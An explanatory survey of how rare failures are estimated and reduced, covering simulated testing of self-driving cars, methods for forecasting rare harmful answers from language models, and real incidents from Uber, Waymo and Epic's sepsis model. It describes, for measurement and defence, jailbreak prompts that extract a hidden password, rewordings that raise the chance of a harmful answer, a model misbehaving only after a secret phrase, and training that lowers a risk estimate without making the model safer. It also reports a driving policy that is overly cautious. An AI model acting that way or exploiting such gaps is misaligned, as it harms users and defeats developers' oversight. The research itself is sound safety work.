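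The large accelerations on the tracks depend on simplified models of traffic. With the full models, Feng and colleagues expected to need about 10,000 laps instead of 10 million, which was still too many for a university group. An acceleration of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times is therefore a better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic than the maximum of 100,000. A press release from Mcity at the University of Michigan, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), reports a saving of 99.99% of test miles, equivalent to an acceleration of 10,000 times.

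To check the weighted estimates for the 400-metre highway, the researchers simulated 234 million journeys in ordinary traffic and 3.15 million accelerated journeys in trained traffic. The car crashed on one ordinary journey in 6.3 million and on one accelerated journey in about 310. After weighting, the overall crash rates and the rates for different types of crash agreed within the precision of the tests. But the ordinary journeys included only about 37 crashes, so the crash rate estimated from them has a standard error of about 16%. If the accelerated tests missed a type of failure that causes 5% of crashes, the comparison might not reveal it.

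### From testing a vehicle to training it

All of these results concern testing. Feng and colleagues suggest that the near-misses their method produces could also help train self-driving cars faster, but leave this for future study. Mcity also describes faster training as a possibility in its press release. A later paper, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), starts its simulations in critical states and again uses dense reinforcement learning to generate tests.

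Training a car on exaggerated danger, unlike testing it, can make it overestimate risk, just as a medical model can when trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. If one pedestrian in 100 steps into the road during training instead of one in 10,000, the car may learn to brake hard for every pedestrian on the pavement. Weighting each event by p/q would correct this, although weights can lose their effect in large networks.

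*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) applies adversarial training to the driving policy, the part of the system that decides how to drive. It draws episodes from a library of traffic scenarios and uses a reward that encourages the car to complete its route and heavily penalises collisions. The balance between these two terms partly determines how cautious the policy becomes.

### Self-play

In self-play, copies of the same policy control all the vehicles, so new conflicts arise as the policy changes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play to train a network that plans a car's path directly from camera images. Its simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles as plain boxes, so it can generate 50,000 steps of driving per second on one graphics processor.

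The training had three stages. First, a small teacher network with exact information about nearby vehicles and the road learned to drive by trial and error over 25 billion steps. Randomly varied rewards made some copies of it drive cautiously and others aggressively. Next, a larger student network drove all the vehicles using images from the simulator, and the teacher supplied the path to take from each situation the student reached. Finally, the researchers adapted the student's image processing to real photographs and left its planning unchanged.

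They tested the result on HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real streets. The table compares three versions of DrivoR, a driving network, by their driving scores at each level of difficulty. SimScale adds simulated examples of how to recover from unusual positions:

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying human drivers | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
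| Copying human drivers, with SimScale | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| Self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

Self-play had the highest average score, but only by 0.4 points, and the lowest score at the extreme level, where other vehicles try hardest to cause a crash. Rowe and colleagues say that copying human drivers worked better only at this level, but in their table copying also scored higher at the easy level. On NAVSIM-v2, another benchmark, self-play scored 50.1, copying human drivers 48.3, and copying with SimScale 54.7.

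Another experiment compared three students that used a simpler version of DrivoR and learned from the simulator. The one that only copied recorded driving scored 18.6 on HUGSIM, one that drove a single vehicle and learned from the teacher's corrections scored 30.1, and one that drove every vehicle scored 33.2. Letting students practice recovering from their own mistakes therefore added 11.5 points, and self-play added another 3.1.

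Results at the extreme level give some evidence that the self-play network was too cautious. It tended to give way to aggressive vehicles and often got stuck, completing 35.4% of its routes on average. The network that copied human drivers completed 47.1%, but it drove fast and sometimes outran trouble. Across the whole benchmark, its average speed in collisions was 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for self-play. Someone who cares mainly about injuries might therefore prefer the self-play network, despite its lower completion rate at the extreme level.

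Self-play also generates only some kinds of rare events. Other vehicles could behave in new ways during training, but pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements, so the student never encountered a pedestrian running into the road unless the recordings included one. Gigapixel can't represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting.

### Failures missing from the simulator

Making rare events more frequent doesn't help if the simulator can't produce them. In the aircraft tests, the sensors had no noise, and Feng and colleagues varied only the traffic and the shape of the road. Suppose their car also crashes once in a million journeys because it fails to see another vehicle. Its real crash rate would then be about seven times the simulated rate of one in 6.3 million. Simulating more journeys would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

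Some researchers have also begun to simulate perception failures. *Acceleration method for generating perception failure scenarios based on editing Markov process* (2024) removes non-critical states in the same way from scenes in underground car parks, aiming to generate situations that cause a car to misperceive its surroundings.

Generative world models can also add missing events. They learn from recordings how a scene changes over time and can then produce new scenes, such as a flooded motorway. Rowe and colleagues describe generative models as one way to get realistic sensor data, but warn that realistic simulators run far more slowly than simple ones. They suggest using generative methods to create rare starting situations for self-play, but didn't test this.

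A company's video of a convincing flood shows that its model can generate one, but not that cars trained on such videos drive better. To test that, the company could train two copies of the same driving system on equal amounts of data, one with generated floods and one without, and compare them on recordings of real floods. Estimating a crash rate from generated scenes is harder, because each scene needs a weight that depends on how often such scenes occur on real roads.

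## Estimating and reducing rare failures of language models

Engineers can test a language model without a simulator by running the model itself on prompts, but their budgets allow far fewer prompts than it will receive after release. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

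### Failures too rare for a test set

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a test set of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of producing none, but a billion queries would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 queries with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, or three million failures per billion queries.

If a model receives Q queries and fails on each with probability p, the expected number of failures is Q × p. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ by orders of magnitude in the number of failures after release. It estimates p by giving each model the same 90 prompts repeatedly, for 9,000 answers in all. Even if those answers were independent, seeing no failures in 9,000 would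 rule out only failure rates above one in 3,000.

Repeating a prompt matters because language models normally choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. A model that refuses a request once may comply later. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

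| Model | One answer, always using the likeliest token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes also add up over 10,000 answers. If it mislabeled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 63% of requests would have at least one mislabeled answer. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the rarest failures may still be the judge's errors.

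### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from each test query by estimating its elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows a certain behaviour. A model will usually refuse a query whether its elicitation probability is 1% or 10⁻⁹, but a probability of 1% is a warning sign.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. A test on 1,000 queries gives a rough value for Q(1,000) but none for Q(100,000). To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score that rises with p:

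ψ = −log(−log p)

They take the ten highest scores in the test set and note the share S of test queries that reaches each one. With 1,000 queries, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth highest. Then they fit a straight line

log S = aψ + b

and extend it to S = 1/n, which gives the forecast

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which log S is approximately linear in the score when scores are high.

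Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. From the first threshold to the second, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If this trend continues, −log p falls by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 6.1 at 10,000 and 4.1 at 100,000. The forecast p for the top query in 100,000 is therefore e^(−4.1), or about 1.7%. Someone who sent that query 100 times would have an 81% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

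Extrapolating log p directly would have given 1% at 10,000 queries, 100% at 100,000 and probabilities above 100% beyond that. Taking the logarithm twice keeps every forecast below 100%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they chose a single fixed sentence containing harmful information as the behaviour, because they could calculate its probability without sampling answers. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

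The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, instead of using only the highest ten, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average to bring the overall average to 1.7 orders of magnitude, so an individual forecast can be badly wrong.

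A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high because it falsely reassures developers. Forecasts from the ten highest scores were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The method did better on a related task, forecasting how many queries have an elicitation probability above a threshold such as 50% when the test set was too small to be expected to contain any. With 1,000 test queries, its average error was 0.76 orders of magnitude, while the baseline's was 4.04. A bell curve fitted to typical queries can give a badly wrong estimate of how quickly extreme ones become rarer.

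A deployment can also be risky without any single risky query. If each query i gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a 10⁻⁵ probability of eliciting a behavior, the probability that at least one does is 63%. Estimates of this overall risk were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude with 1,000 test queries, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

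A fixed sentence is only a stand-in, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telling keyword. The average forecast error for the riskiest query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because the probabilities were higher, and a forecast of a probability near 1 can't be far off in either direction without being obviously wrong.

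In all these tests, the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, and there were at most 1,000 times as many later queries. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean predicting for a million times as many. Attackers also change their queries when a model refuses, so a forecast based on last month's queries may not hold for next month's. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts continuously after release.

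### Searching for rare outputs

Elicitation probabilities concern random answers to a given query. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, instead studies how often a random query makes a model pick one particular token. The model always picks its most likely token, so only the query is random.

Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words. For each combination of model and input type, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities by running the models on more than four billion random inputs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Most of the tokens would never appear in that many runs of plain sampling.

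Two of their methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that lead to the output token. One raises the probability of each input token according to how much that token alone makes the output more likely. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. The random walk did better on larger models, where Wu and Hilton believe such combinations are more common.

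Their main alternative extrapolates from activations and never looks for an input that produces the token. It runs the model on random inputs and splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. If the parts are independent, a part from one input can be paired with a part from any other, so 65,536 real activations provide 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would lead to the token. (Mechanistic anomaly detection also uses activations, but to flag individual answers, not to estimate how often failures occur.)

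Both importance-sampling methods beat this recombination method, which beat fitting a bell curve to the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit. Fitting the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because search can't always succeed. For example, SHA-256 scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen number, but treating the output as random gives the probability of getting that number, about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A language model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase would pose a similar problem for search, though the probability of that failure may be much harder to estimate.

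### The cost of underestimating

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate e of a true probability p with the loss

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so the researchers adjusted every method's estimates before calculating the loss. They used a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

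*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable exponent. With an exponent of 1.5, the loss penalizes estimates that are ten times too low and ten times too high about equally. With an exponent of 2, it is almost identical to Wu and Hilton's loss, except at or very close to zero.

They also introduce an estimator that applies multilevel splitting (reaching a rare event through a series of more common ones) to activations. The levels measure how close an activation comes to producing the token. A distribution fitted to real activations keeps the method from drifting into activations that no input would cause.

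On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the ranking of methods depended on the loss function. When it penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates more, recombination did better than splitting because it usually overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. The search methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so their estimate was zero.

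A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may therefore prefer recombination, since a needless delay does less harm than a disaster. But someone using recombination to choose which of 1,000 possible failures to investigate first would waste effort on the ones it overestimates most. Multiplying the estimates from splitting by a safety factor would also guard against underestimates, though the factor might have to be large because splitting's errors vary more from token to token than recombination's.

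The benchmark is least reliable for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in four billion inputs, so the estimate used as its true probability has a relative standard error of about 50%.

### Estimating the risk of harmful answers

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers rather than single tokens, using models with up to 14 billion parameters instead of tiny ones. They draw answers from a proposal model, an altered version of the original that gives harmful answers more often. Altering the model more heavily produces more harmful answers but can also make the importance weights very uneven.

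The method can estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. With plain sampling, 500 answers would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. Overall, the method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

The comparison is rough for the rarest failures, because the reference estimates came from 10,000 ordinary answers to each request, which contain one harmful answer on average when the probability is 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful. The estimate will miss any type of harmful answer that the original model occasionally gives but the proposal model never does, as the pendulum estimates missed falls to one side.

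Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 0.15%. Plain sampling could not check a probability as small as five in a trillion, but the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers after fewer attempts.

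They then accurately predicted the highest risk among 70% of the rewordings from estimates for the other 30%. This was easier than forecasting for new users, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both sets.

The method requires access to the model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours from a model's answers alone. It uses a second language model to define a distribution of prompts, then moves step by step towards prompts with more severe results. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimates how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 use excessive computing resources. These probabilities apply to the artificial distribution of prompts, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting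 how many failures real users will see.

### From an estimate to a training loss

If developers can estimate a failure probability, they can train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, only inputs that cause a failure add to the estimate. Lowering it therefore means finding such inputs and training the model to handle them correctly, which is essentially adversarial training.

Wu and Hilton point out that minimising an estimated failure probability is more general than adversarial training, because the estimate doesn't have to come from a search for inputs that cause failures. Minimising an estimate based on activations could make a failure less likely even if nobody has found such an input.

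Training might also lower such an estimate without making the model safer. The recombination method assumes that two parts of the activations are independent, so a model could get a lower estimate by failing only when the parts occur in an unusual combination whose probability the method underestimates. Wu and Hilton didn't train any models to lower these estimates.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) goes further by estimating a network's expected loss without running it on any samples. This was substantially more efficient than sampling for wide, simple networks that hadn't been trained. The paper suggests the approach could eventually make training much more efficient when rare events dominate the loss.

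### An early test of adversarial training

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how far adversarial training could reduce rare failures (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The researchers used a language model to continue short stories and a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through. The models were small by current standards, and the task was deliberately harmless.

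After training the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, the researchers attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one. First, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's injury score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

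Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures were also less serious and more often described injuries indirectly. But ten contractors working eight-hour days with the tool would still have found about 185 failures a day.

On ordinary test examples, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. Two misses are compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test couldn't have detected even a large improvement. Ziegler and colleagues kept misses this rare by setting a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless examples. This hardly affected the quality of the stories because the generator could try again, but rejecting a quarter of good answers would be a bigger problem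 for a system that has to answer a particular question.

### Why forecasts go wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, return to the line through the ten highest scores. They ask what makes its forecasts wrong and whether training can make a model's failures easier to predict. For a large enough test set, they split the error, the forecast minus the highest score that later occurs, into four parts:

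error = T + C − G + remainder

The rank term, T, comes from using a few random scores to predict the largest score in a much bigger sample. It makes forecasts too high on average for almost any practical choice of sample sizes. Random scatter among the ten scores tends to flatten the fitted line, which raises the forecast. Training can't remove this bias, but a forecast that is too high is safer than one that is too low. The bias may also explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low.

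C, the curvature term, appears when the plot of log S against the score isn't straight. The forecast is above the true maximum if high scores become rarer faster than the line predicts, and below it if they become rarer more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several measures of risk in a large collection of real chatbot conversations and found that the shapes differed greatly between measures and between sample sizes, so no single correction would suit them all.

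G, the occupancy term, is the most dangerous because it makes forecasts too low. It appears when a rare type of input with a high failure risk is missing from the test set but occurs after release. Suppose one prompt in 300 uses an unusually effective attack. A test set of 44 prompts has an 86% chance of containing no such prompt, while 900 later prompts contain three on average. If the attack is missing from the test set, the ten highest test scores contain no information about it, even if they lie on a perfect line. The remainder covers other departures from the assumptions, such as an upper limit on the scores.

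### Training for predictable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is the forecastability loss, which measures how badly the line predicts the highest scores in a larger sample:

L = Σ wⱼ · (forecast for rank j − actual score at rank j)²

Rank 1 is the highest score in the larger sample, rank 2 the next highest, and so on. The weights wⱼ give each order of magnitude of deployment size equal importance. Both the forecast and the actual scores depend on the model's parameters, so gradient descent can adjust those parameters to reduce the difference between the two.

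Each training step works as follows:

1. Split a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set.
2. Fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and forecast the highest scores in the deployment set.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the forecast error, but block any part of the adjustment that would make a prompt riskier.
4. Add a penalty that keeps the model good at its main task.

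The block in step 3 is necessary because a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. Forecasts are too high on average, so without the block, training often raised the real risks to match them. With the block, training can directly correct a forecast that is too low only by making the riskiest prompts safer. A new random split at every step prevents the model from memorising which prompts belong to which set.

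Failures can be predictable without being rare. If a model fails on exactly 1% of queries in every sample, its failure rate is easy to forecast, but the model may still be too dangerous to release.

### A password game and a maze of traps

In the first experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a one-word password and instructed it never to reveal the word. They defined a prompt's risk as the probability that the model's next token would be the password. Most prompts were moderately effective jailbreaks, but about one in 300 was a much stronger attack that an algorithm had optimised against the model. They trained on prompts for 33 passwords and tested on 7 others.

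They compared the forecastability loss with direct training, which lowers the probability of revealing the password. Both reduced the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. Direct training changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations over 100 times as much as the forecastability loss did, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Stopping direct training earlier might have avoided some of this change, since a much smaller reduction would be enough.

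In the second experiment, a small network had to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. Most grids had no traps, but about one in 650 was full of them. The risk score was the network's regret, the difference between its expected reward and the best possible one. The forecastability loss cut the worst regret on new grids by a factor of 3.5, and direct training cut it by a factor of 2.6. Both methods also slightly improved the network's average reward.

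The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became. "Corrected" forecasts also use a simple formula, fitted to the training examples, that rescales and shifts each forecast:

| Experiment | Original model | Direct training | Forecastability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password game | 1 | under 20 | about 60 |
| Password game, corrected | under 20 | under 20 | about 75 |
| Grid | 1 | 15 | 14 |
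| Grid, corrected | 6 | 26 | 52 |

Because these errors are squared, a 60-fold improvement means the forecasts missed by roughly an eighth as much. In the password game, where the errors are in log-probability, a forecast that was off by eight orders of magnitude would then be off by about one. On the grids, the forecastability loss was better than direct training only after the correction.

Schwarzer and Niekum also ran the password game three times with an 8-billion-parameter model. The forecastability loss again did better than only correcting the forecasts, but the improvement was smaller, mainly because the original forecasts were already more accurate. They didn't test direct training at that size.

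The password score is also narrow because it counts a leak only if the password is the next token. An answer that began "The password is" would not count as a leak at that point, even if the password followed. Measuring the risk of whole answers would require sampling, which makes the loss harder to calculate and minimise.

Both experiments also included the rare type of input in the training data. The 7 test passwords were new, but the model had trained against optimised attacks on the other 33, and the network had trained on other grids full of traps. The experiments therefore show that training can reduce forecast errors from a rare type of failure that developers already know about and can generate in large numbers. They don't show that training would improve forecasts for a type of attack missing from both the training pool and the test set.

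## What deployed systems show

Deployed systems also encounter situations that no test set or simulator included. Crash investigations, recall filings and hospital studies describe some of these in enough detail to show what was unusual, whether the system detected it and what its operators changed. In several of the best-documented cases, the system detected something, but the response was wrong or too late.

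### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

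| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
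| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time. But the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so such a crossing may well have been rare. But it was easy to anticipate, since four signs on the central reservation warned people not to cross there.

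At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 243 feet away. With the hardest braking the software allowed, it could have stopped in about 140 feet.

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator got no alert during that second. After the delay, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design didn't allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

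The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB calls this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car had last alerted her to take control 19 minutes before the crash. Rare failures are therefore a problem for the human fallback too, because people find it harder to keep watching a system that goes a long time without failing. Uber had also removed a second operator from its cars and rarely checked the recordings of the remaining one.

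Volvo's own emergency braking was off as well. Uber's system disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's changes after the crash did not require a better anomaly detector. The company changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes and to brake hard even when that can only make a collision less severe. It also kept Volvo's braking system on, put a second operator back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time.

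### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its filing to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars' software had long included a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

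The cars had therefore detected the bus but gave priority to the wrong rule. An update introduced the failure, which shows why the count of miles without a failure restarts after each update.

Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such cases, and all 3,067 cars had a fix by 17 November. There were 12 citations but no collisions.

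By late January, Waymo had received at least four more violations in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

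This car stopped when it was uncertain and handed the decision to a person, which is what most designers of detectors hope for, but the person made the wrong decision. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was loading.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the known incidents happened after it. The fix may still have reduced incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the inquiry opened about a year after it, so even if the fix had cut the weekly number of incidents by three quarters, most would still have come later. But it didn't remove every cause, and a better rule for waiting can't correct a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

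### Floods, roadworks and a power failure

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded section that it couldn't safely cross. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The company had no permanent remedy yet, so it stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. This restriction relies on weather information and maps, so it works even if the car still responds poorly to water. But passengers can't get a ride there while it applies, including on many days when the road turns out to be dry.

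Roadworks caused a similar recall. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A better detector would help with the first problem but not the second. Waymo restricted motorway driving, updated the software in June and made its remote assistants better able to help a car that has entered a construction zone.

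Five of the six Phoenix events happened on a single day, and so did all seven near San Francisco. The rule of three assumes independent trials, but cars that run the same software and meet the same closure are not independent. A fleet can drive for months without a failure and then have seven in a day, so a clean record is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it would be if failures were independent.

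Stopping can also be the wrong response. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) describes how Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights were out. A single stationary car is usually a nuisance, but a power failure affects every car in the area at once. Remote assistance could have the same weakness, since there may suddenly be more cars that need help than people available to give it.

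### Failures without a count of successes

Recall filings include only failures that somebody noticed, and they leave out the times a car correctly waited for a bus. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, it judged that similar earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. School buses are also unusually well observed. The bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms to record vehicles that failed to stop, whereas a car that misjudges a closed lane at night may leave no record outside the company.

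Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week and do better than human drivers. He said people in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Waymo had about two dozen there by January. Judging his claim requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met. If Waymo's cars accounted for one encounter in 100, human drivers in their place would have committed about 100 violations a year and Waymo would look better, but at one encounter in 1,000 the figure would be 10 and Waymo would look worse.

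### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals provide better evidence in this respect because they can count patients as well as failures. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the alerts in two county emergency departments did not reach a meaningful sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases caught) and that random alerts had a similar specificity.

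Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had defined it using billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise and not clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic also replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports. That is true, but the model would also miss more patients with sepsis, and its AUROC would stay the same.

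Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it in live use at four health systems, over 227,091 patient visits. For comparison, they set each system's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged visits with sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
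|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The second version was better than the first at every site. The first had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and only 7–14% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. But the right threshold varied so much between sites that Michigan would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases if it had used Emory's.

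The true sensitivity is also lower than 60%, because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, when the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the alerts caught about 42% of cases.

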